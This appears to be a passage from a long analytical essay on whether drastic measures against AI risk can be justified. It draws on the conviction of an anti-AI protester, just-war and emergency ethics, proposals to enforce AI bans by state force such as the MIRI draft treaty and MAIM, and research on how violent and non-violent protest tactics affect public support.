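Under California's standard jury instructions, a defendant who pleads necessity must show it is more likely than not that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than they avoided, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. They must also show that they believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have agreed. Kaufmyn had an unusually well-qualified witness in Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.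 But even expert evidence that AI may cause extinction supports only part of the defence, because it doesn't show that blocking one company's doors would help prevent extinction.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, Krueger said the jury had rejected the necessity defence and predicted that Kaufmyn might be remembered as the Rosa Parks of AI risk. We can't tell from the verdict which part of the defence the jurors found unconvincing.

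The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, Kaufmyn's lawyer said. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August, and International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. By the time she was sentenced, Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside City Hall instead. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn says the city's legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

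## What may states do that individuals may not?

Many people who condemn private violence against AI companies want governments to stop those companies, by force if necessary. Governments already use force in ways that citizens may not. For example, a court may imprison a thief, but a neighbour may not. The thief, however, has broken the law. It is harder to say whether a government may also kill innocent people, start a war or monitor its whole population to prevent a catastrophe.

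### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a government may deliberately kill innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and much worse than ordinary defeat. His example was Britain in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were almost the only weapon that could reach Germany. Walzer thought this might have justified bombing German cities, but that any such justification had ended by the middle of 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany. Most of the several hundred thousand German civilians killed by the bombing died after that.

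Walzer's position is a form of threshold deontology that also requires the danger to be close. He knew that nobody could be sure the bombing would help, and described the choice as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". It was a poor wager at the time, since only about one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it, according to an August 1941 British study of aerial photographs.

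Walzer didn't think a private person could kill a bystander to save their own life, and he admitted in 1977 that he wasn't sure why a community should be allowed to do more. He later argued that a political community hands on a way of life from one generation to the next, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its members. The philosopher Tony Coady objects that this favours states, since a stateless people can face destruction too. He argues that either they may also attack civilians in a supreme emergency or nobody may, and he prefers the second answer. Walzer partly conceded the point, allowing that terrorism might be defensible against imminent genocide if it had some chance of success, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced such a threat.

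If the exception depends on the danger rather than on who acts, someone who fears extinction could try to claim it. Extinction is certainly bad enough to qualify. But they would also have to show that it was imminent, that killing civilians had a real chance of preventing it, and that nothing else had a reasonable chance of doing so.

In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", Walzer described a politician who opposes torture and must decide whether to order it. A captured rebel leader probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. Walzer thought the politician should give the order but would be guilty of a serious wrong, and that a good politician would feel this guilt. Critics such as Kai Nielsen argue that a politician who feels terrible about giving the order has still done nothing wrong if it was the best thing to do.

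Walzer also noticed that the state punishes people who commit civil disobedience, breaking its laws for moral reasons, but usually nobody punishes a leader who breaks moral rules for reasons of state. This is a reason to be more suspicious of drastic measures by governments, since the person who decides on them is seldom punished for a mistake.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

A German law that came into force in January 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, but only if the hijackers were going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006. Some of its reasons concerned the limits on using the armed forces inside Germany, which the court relaxed in 2012. Its other reasons, which still stand, concerned the passengers' right to life and human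 dignity.

The court held that the state would be treating the passengers as objects if it killed them to save other people. It rejected the government side's argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway, holding that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It also dismissed as unrealistic the argument that people who board a plane accept the risk of being shot down. The judges pointed out that the minister would have to decide very quickly, on reports that might be wrong. They had no objection on grounds of dignity to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because the attackers were responsible for the danger. Philosophers would say that only the attackers were liable.

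For a consequentialist, this was an unusually easy case, because the victims had only minutes to live. If a state may not kill them, it would have great difficulty justifying the deaths of healthy people based on a forecast about a new technology.

But the court did not decide whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives when an attack aims to destroy the state and its legal order, which leaves room for something like a supreme emergency. It also did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot down a plane anyway would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order despite the ruling, and appealed to an emergency that stands above the law.

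The ruling also suggests that the state can have less freedom than an individual. A pilot who makes a terrible choice in a crisis can hope for mercy afterwards, but a parliament that passes such a law announces in advance that the state will kill certain innocent people, whom it has a duty to protect as citizens, whenever the conditions are met.

### Attacking before the danger arrives

A country starts a *pre-emptive* war because an enemy is about to attack it, and a *preventive* war to stop an attack that might come later. International lawyers often judge pre-emption by a test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in the 1840s after British forces had destroyed an American steamer. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The United Nations Charter of 1945 seems stricter, because it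 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers still disagree about whether this allows pre-emption, but few think it allows preventive war.

The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, though historians dispute whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel's strike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981 was preventive, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously. The American government called the 2003 invasion of Iraq pre-emption, but no Iraqi attack was imminent, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons that were the main reason for the war.

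The case for preventive war is that a danger may be much harder to stop later. The main objection is that almost every country has a rival that might become dangerous. If fear of a future attack justified war, both sides of many rivalries could claim the right to strike first, and each would then have more reason to fear the other. McMahan also objects that soldiers whose country has not attacked anyone, and may not have decided to, have often done nothing that would make them liable to be killed.

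The early Cold War seriously tested the argument. For a few years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some intelligent people thought this was the last chance to prevent a nuclear war that could destroy civilisation. Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war for the sake of peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

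The nuclear war that advocates of preventive war feared has not happened, and a preventive war would probably have killed millions of people. But they may not have overestimated the danger. John F. Kennedy later estimated that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one in three and a one in two chance of leading to nuclear war. If he was right, restraint turned out well partly through luck.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

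In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more general reason for governments to take drastic powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people.

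The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities with which the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly disapprove of what they are doing.
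2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to remove it.

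Cheap weapons of mass destruction are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might instead give powerful states a strong reason to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, such as much worse global warming. It might also have a hidden flaw that causes an accident.

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world. The first is to restrict technology, but stopping it altogether would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. The second, changing people's motives, would do little against cheap weapons, since halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%. He therefore puts most weight on the other two, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. Policing deals mainly with individuals, while global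 governance deals with states that have reasons to do harm or refuse to police their own citizens.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a device around the neck that continuously records sound and video. AI systems look for suspicious behaviour and pass it to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's GDP. He also expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

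### Does Bostrom recommend mass surveillance?

The philosopher Émile Torres wrote in 2021 that Bostrom had argued for seriously considering a global system that would monitor everyone in real time. Some newspapers and websites had gone further and presented surveillance as his plan for saving humanity.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not recommend building the Panopticon, and he explicitly gives no overall judgment about surveillance or world government. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason for strengthening them, which other considerations might outweigh. In practice, he suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biological laboratories.

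Torres's wording is still fairly accurate, because Bostrom clearly wants people to consider surveillance seriously. He argues that waiting for a clear danger could be too late, since the warning might come only hours or days ahead, and suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He discusses the benefits at length but says almost nothing about the arguments against, saying that readers already know them. A reader could reasonably conclude that he favours the system.

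The most serious of those arguments is that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan similarly argued that the example of freer and richer countries has weakened totalitarian governments, and that a world government would have no such neighbours.

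This objection is stronger than it may first appear, because Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the loss of 15% of the world's population. Humanity could probably recover from that, but by definition could not recover from a permanent tyranny. To use invented figures, suppose surveillance cuts the chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people from 10% to 2%, but creates a 3% chance of permanent world tyranny. The lower risk of disaster saves 96 million lives in expectation. But anyone who thinks such a tyranny would be as bad as the deaths of all 8 billion people must weigh this against an expected loss equivalent to 240 million lives.

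Bostrom replies that designers could divide control of the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Divided control might work while the bodies stayed independent, but a would-be dictator would try to end that independence. The second reply depends on a guess about politics, and a system that already exists, even on standby, is easier to abuse than one that a government still has to build.

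### Enforcing a ban on superhuman AI

In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky proposed enforcing an AI ban by airstrike if necessary. He also wanted governments to put preventing extinction from AI above preventing nuclear war, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he applies this to North Korea, which is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He thinks that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but thinks the strike should go ahead despite that risk.

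In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

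Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. A member state may take them when it has credible evidence that someone is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", prohibited activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. It must also publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

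These conditions closely resemble the ones that philosophers place on defensive harm, except on imminence. The law of self-defence requires an imminent *attack*, while Article XII requires only that the prohibited *work* be imminent, even if that work would take years to produce anything dangerous. The draft calls this self-defence and pre-emption, but many of the strikes it allows would be preventive by the usual definitions.

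Another weakness is that any member may act on its own judgment. An Executive Council reviews each action for compliance with the article, but in an emergency it could do so only afterwards. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so the countries most able to carry out a strike would also help to judge it. The draft does provide a faster way to settle suspicions, by requiring a country accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters hope this is quick enough that other countries will wait.

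Members would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. The draft also allows strikes against countries that never joined and so never made that promise. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain a possible target. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates more. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

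### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states might use force against AI projects even without a treaty. If one country seemed about to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would threaten to sabotage the project. The three named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of intervention could be enough to deter a dangerous project.

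The three say that they are describing deterrence, not advocating attacks. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can predict that states will threaten each other without wanting them to, but a reply to critics that September made it harder to maintain. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that states make their threats clearer and arrange them in steps of increasing severity. If a rival races ahead anyway, they suggest "escalating interventions" to show that it should stop. If a huge fleet of AI systems were designing its own successors without human help, they think that "disruption would clearly be warranted". This is conditional support for some attacks, though the aim is to make them unnecessary.

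Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. But building a powerful technology is not yet an attack, and the builder may not intend one. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call both "preemption", though "prevention" would again be the more usual word. Their argument is more convincing if the danger is that nobody will be able to control the system, because the builder's intentions would then offer no protection.

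Other critics doubt that the threats would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence, and he and Oscar Delaney question whether the sabotage would be reliable enough. David Abecassis, who later helped to draft the treaty, argued that sabotage would not deter a determined country, since at worst it would lose a project it would otherwise have had to give up. He also thought that AI might go from designing its successors to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that even an imperfect threat would slow a reckless country and push it towards safer methods.

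*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works without escalation only if the important people on each side already share certain beliefs about the danger, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard or doesn't agree. Clearer threats would only partly solve this problem. The paper also expects such a regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. But it accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's point that an unrestrained race would increase the risk of war too. So the danger of escalation is a strong objection to MAIM only if states have some calmer option, such as a treaty.

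MAIM differs morally from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to kill millions of civilians, which Walzer thought could be tolerated only because the nuclear age was a permanent supreme emergency. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage data centres, which might kill few people or none and is therefore much easier to justify. Sabotage is also more likely to happen, because states would carry it out to prevent the feared disaster rather than to retaliate for one.

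### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky supports airstrikes by states and condemns attacks by individuals, which his critics find inconsistent. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he answers that the two kinds of force affect people's lives differently, because the state's violence in a well-run country is predictable and avoidable. People know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. The threat comes from a short list of authorities, such as the country and the city, whose rules even a fairly dull person can learn. The rules may be unjust, but people can keep themselves safe by obeying them.

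Private attackers could announce clear rules too, but anyone can become an attacker. If a researcher stopped work to satisfy an attacker who feared extinction, another attacker might target the researcher, blaming the delay for a relative's death from cancer. No behaviour would be safe, whereas a single law against building superintelligence adds only one prohibition.

This is a good explanation of why most people fear vigilantes more than police officers, but force can be predictable and avoidable without being legitimate. A protection racket offers the same bargain, since shopkeepers who pay on time come to no harm. The gang running it lacks a public process for making its rules, courts that can overrule it, and a way for its victims to remove it from power. Many states lack these too. One commenter on the essay points out that governments often make exceptions to their own rules, for instance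 when prosecutors choose whom to charge, and can be hostile to accountability. The commenter cites the English Civil War, in which Parliament claimed to be defending laws that the king was breaking.

The objection shows that state force is not always lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. It does little to justify a lone attacker, who acts without any rules or courts, but it raises a problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think that ambiguity about what would provoke sabotage can be useful, and that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. Anonymous sabotage under unclear rules is neither predictable nor from a known source, so by Yudkowsky's test it is closer to private violence than to law. Article XII, with its published conditions and statements, meets that test much better.

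Even when a strike would be lawful, the people who give the orders may be the only ones who can prevent it. The North Korean government could prevent an attack on its data centre by closing it, but a technician on the night shift could not, and might not be free to resign. A warning would give the staff a chance to leave, but it would also give the government time to move the chips or put prisoners inside. If civilians stayed in the building, the states planning the strike would face a version of the German court's problem. They could reply that these deaths would be a side effect, whereas the court was considering people the state would shoot at directly. That difference may be enough to justify the strike under the doctrine of double effect, but only if the danger is sufficiently serious and well established.

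The law may never act. The same commenter expects people to defend themselves when they have no recourse, and does not even hope that all sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. But campaigners in a democracy have recourse even if they fail, because they can try to persuade voters and legislators. People in most of the world have less, because they have no vote in the United States or China and depend on their own governments to bargain for them. If all those governments failed, Yudkowsky would still reject private attacks, mainly because he thinks they would be futile. His distinction explains why law is the better instrument, but it doesn't by itself show that people must never act without it.

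The remaining objection is that a strike could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defiant project has a 10% chance of causing extinction and that destroying it removes the danger, but that the strike has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. In expectation, the strike prevents 800 million deaths and causes 200 million. If the project's chance of causing extinction is only 2%, the strike prevents 160 million deaths and does more harm than good. The same is true at 4% if the country has an even chance of rebuilding the project in secret. A government would have to choose between such estimates with no reliable way of telling which was right.

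Planners can reduce the danger of war but cannot remove it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some problems they would have to solve first, such as how a country could show that its strikes would hit only data centres and not cities, and which emergency channels could stop a crisis from growing. Yudkowsky hopes that very clear warnings would make the strikes unnecessary, and blames some past wars on governments misreading each other's intentions.

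Making a threat may be right even if carrying it out would be a disaster, because a threat that works kills nobody. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described this puzzle for nuclear weapons in 1978. To deter an attack, a government may have to sincerely intend a retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out, since by then deterrence has already failed. The countries enforcing an AI treaty could face a milder version. If a nuclear power defied them, they would have to decide whether destroying one data centre was still worth the risk of war. If other governments expected them to back down, the threat wouldn't work as a deterrent.

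## Do drastic tactics reduce the harm they are aimed at?

The third premise of the argument for drastic measures is that they would make the catastrophe less likely. No study has measured how any tactic affects the probability of a global catastrophe. Researchers have measured whether campaigns reached their goals, how people voted after riots, and what survey respondents thought of protesters. The tactics they studied range from blocking a road to fighting a civil war, and a finding about one is weak evidence about another.

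### Wars and uprisings since 1900

In the best-known comparison, the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of major non-violent resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They argued that non-violent campaigns attract more participants and seem more legitimate.

These figures are weak evidence about sabotage or assassination, though people often quote them against violence of every kind. The data set covers 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or free a territory, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). "Violent" meant warfare, typically with at least 1,000 battle casualties, a threshold later lowered to 25. The data include no measure of riots, vandalism or sabotage, as Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about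 the empirical success* (2025) points out.

The "non-violent" campaigns were not entirely peaceful either. Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, found that these campaigns increasingly involve some violence by participants. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether a mostly peaceful campaign would do better or worse with some rioting. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, which largely defends this research, accepts that scholars should pay more attention to such violence. Kadivar and Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, studied it in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004, and found that political liberalisation was more likely after riots. But people may riot more readily when a regime is already weakening, so the riots may not have caused the change.

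The main comparison between violent and non-violent campaigns has a similar problem, because violent campaigns may face tougher opponents. Rebels often take up arms because their government shoots peaceful protesters. A later reanalysis found that the advantage of non-violence was not statistically significant and depended on which campaigns the sample included.

Peaceful campaigns have also succeeded less often since 2001, according to Chenoweth and Shay. In 2020 Chenoweth put the success rate since 2010 at under 34% for non-violent revolutions and 8% for violent ones, so violence did not become more promising as peaceful campaigns failed more often.

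A revolution can succeed when enough soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying one government, but people who fear a dangerous technology have to change what many companies and rival states do. The figures on revolutions are therefore weaker evidence against violence in a campaign against such a technology, and also weaker evidence that peaceful protest would work.

### Terrorist groups

In 2006 the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations. Together they achieved three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Hezbollah achieved two of these, both in Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which they lost in 2009. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed.

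Abrahms's explanation is that people infer attackers' aims from the harm they do. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever it has demanded, and sees no point in making concessions.

The count has no comparison group, and some of these organisations would probably have failed by any method because they wanted to destroy a state or remake the world's political order. Jakana Thomas also found contrary evidence in a 2014 study of African civil wars, where rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to be offered talks and concessions. But those rebels were fighting a war that the government wanted to end. Someone who attacks a technology company on their own has much less to bargain with, because they can't promise that anyone else will stop.

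### How people judge violent protesters

Experiments can keep a movement's goal and opponent the same and change only its tactics. Typically, people read a news story in which protesters are either peaceful or violent, then rate their willingness to support the protesters. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results from 4,598 people. Non-violent movements received 0.25 standard deviations more support than violent ones. At that difference, a randomly chosen reader of the peaceful version would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the violent version about 57% of the time.

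The 0.25 figure is the gap between peaceful and violent protest, though people sometimes quote it as the benefit of peaceful protest alone. Some of the studies also had a control or baseline group. Compared with that group, non-violence increased people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual .05 level (p = .090). Violence barely changed it (−0.03).

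On these results, violent protest wins no support but doesn't clearly lose any. PsyPost's *Study on protesting finds non-violence better communicates the illegitimacy of a situation* describes an experiment with a similar result. People who read about campaigners collecting signatures against fracking were more likely to think fracking was wrong, while those who read about protesters throwing projectiles thought much the same as those who read about no protest.

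The true gap may be smaller than 0.25, because Orazani and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. They also counted roadblocks and peaceful occupations as non-violent, because these tactics aren't meant to injure opponents or damage their property, so the result isn't evidence against blockades.

People seem more willing to support a movement's violence if it tried peaceful methods first and they failed. Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, in *Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, ran four experiments with about 450 people each and found this effect in the first three, which concerned imaginary movements. This fits the requirement of necessity, but a real movement would have to convince the public that peaceful methods had failed, and its opponents would deny it. Dahlum and colleagues, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent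 Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries and found that they preferred non-violence mainly because they thought it morally better, rather than more effective. Evidence that violence works would therefore probably not persuade many of them to support it.

These experiments also don't measure intimidation, which can make people give in to an attacker they despise. In 2006 a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up research on monkeys after animal rights activists harassed his family. Other scientists continued such research, and that November the US Congress passed a tougher law against attacks on people who work with animals. An experiment on newspaper readers would not have measured either the activists' success or the government's response.

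### Riots and elections

Studies of real riots can capture some of these wider effects. In an influential 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972, Omar Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. Peaceful protest had the most influence on news coverage and public opinion when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder.

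Wasow estimated that the riots after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Places that have riots differ in other ways from places that don't, so Wasow compared wetter and drier places to isolate the riots' effect. Rain keeps people off the streets but has little other connection with how they vote months later. Commons Library's *Protest movements* cites the study as evidence that activists should avoid violence.

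Riots do not always backfire. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, in which more than 60 people died, local voters became more willing to fund public schools, and both Black and white residents registered to vote in greater numbers. Wasow's finding is therefore strong evidence that violence can backfire in a national election, but not that it always does. Both cases involved large crowds whose grievances many voters already knew. A planned attack by one person over a danger that few people have thought about might have quite different effects.

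### Blockades and property damage

Most of the recent research concerns milder tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights activists, opponents of abortion and opponents of Donald Trump. People were less supportive of movements that blocked highways or vandalised property, and in five of the experiments they also became less supportive of the cause. The dilemma is that the actions most likely to attract attention are also the most likely to reduce support.

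*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment that tested these tactics separately on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Different groups read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies. These declines were larger for more extreme actions.

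*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), a study in Germany, found that a blockade damaged only the protesters' reputation. The researchers gave 1,698 people one of three versions of a news report about a climate protest at the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. On a scale from 1 to 11, readers rated the protesters' actions at 8.0 on average if they stood in a nearby park, but 5.9 if they blocked the street. The average was no higher, at 5.6, when drivers attacked the blockaders, though the attack might have made readers more sympathetic. Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three groups.

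The German participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and were further to the left than the general population. Many probably had firm opinions about climate policy that a single news report couldn't change. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which extreme protests likewise reduced support for the group responsible but not for the wider climate movement. So blockades and vandalism nearly always make the people who carry them out less popular, but the damage to their cause varies between studies.

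There is much less evidence about serious sabotage. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Don't More Climate Activists Turn to Sabotage?* (2025) notes that sabotage remains unpopular within the climate movement, which leaves researchers few cases to study. Surveys also can't show whether sabotage delays a project, which is usually the saboteurs' main aim.

### The radical flank effect

An unpopular group might still help its cause by making other groups look reasonable. The effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing is called the radical flank effect. It can also reduce that support, if the public blames the moderates for what the extremists do.

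*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, on whether one group's radicalism affects support for a more moderate group. Participants first read about one group, whose tactics and aims varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, the first group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 after the peaceful version and 73.2 after the radical one, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was about the same size in an experiment on animal rights groups. Radical aims without radical tactics made little difference to support for the moderate group.

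The radical version combined property damage with attacks on occupied or unoccupied cars, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Simpson and colleagues also warn that reading about both groups in quick succession probably exaggerated the contrast.

Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024.

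The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and may account for much of the overall rise. The researchers estimate that the average growth in awareness of Just Stop Oil would explain only about a third of it. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have encouraged people to compare them.

The four studies disagree about both moderate groups and policy:

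| Study | Tactic | Support for moderate groups | Support for climate policies or demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, climate experiment | Property damage, throwing stones at cars | Rose | No fall |
| Social Change Lab | Motorway disruption | Rose with awareness of the radicals | No significant link with awareness |
| Joly and colleagues | Street blockade | No change | No change |
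| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Occupation, transport blockade, damage to infrastructure | No rise | Fell |

None of these studies found that radical tactics increased support for policy, which matters more to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe than the popularity of a moderate organisation. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, also got mixed results. In their experiment on a British university's catering, support for the moderates was higher when the movement had a radical flank. In their experiment on American opponents of fracking, the only effect they found was lower support for the radicals.

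Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. When the radical group Last Generation had been in the news during the previous 30 days, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised marches. Comments on left-leaning news sites also became more favourable, while those on right-leaning sites became more hostile. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared, and the effect on comments on left-leaning sites was negative. People who comment on news articles are not typical readers, but the result suggests that a survey taken a week after a protest may record an effect that doesn't last.

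Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince the public that moderates and radicals belong together. Social Change Lab suspects that the benefit is greatest in large movements, where the distinction between the two groups is clear. The movement against dangerous AI is smaller and less familiar than the climate movement, and its critics already hold writers who condemn violence responsible for an attack they had no part in. A positive radical flank effect therefore seems less likely in this movement, particularly after violence against a person, which none of these four studies tested.

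### Just Stop Oil's three years

Just Stop Oil began its protests in 2022 to demand that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In March 2025 it announced that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines whether the campaign helped or harmed its cause.

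Just Stop Oil was extremely good at getting attention. Articles about oil and gas licences increased from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of its protests. But in a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. A larger survey found that 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group.

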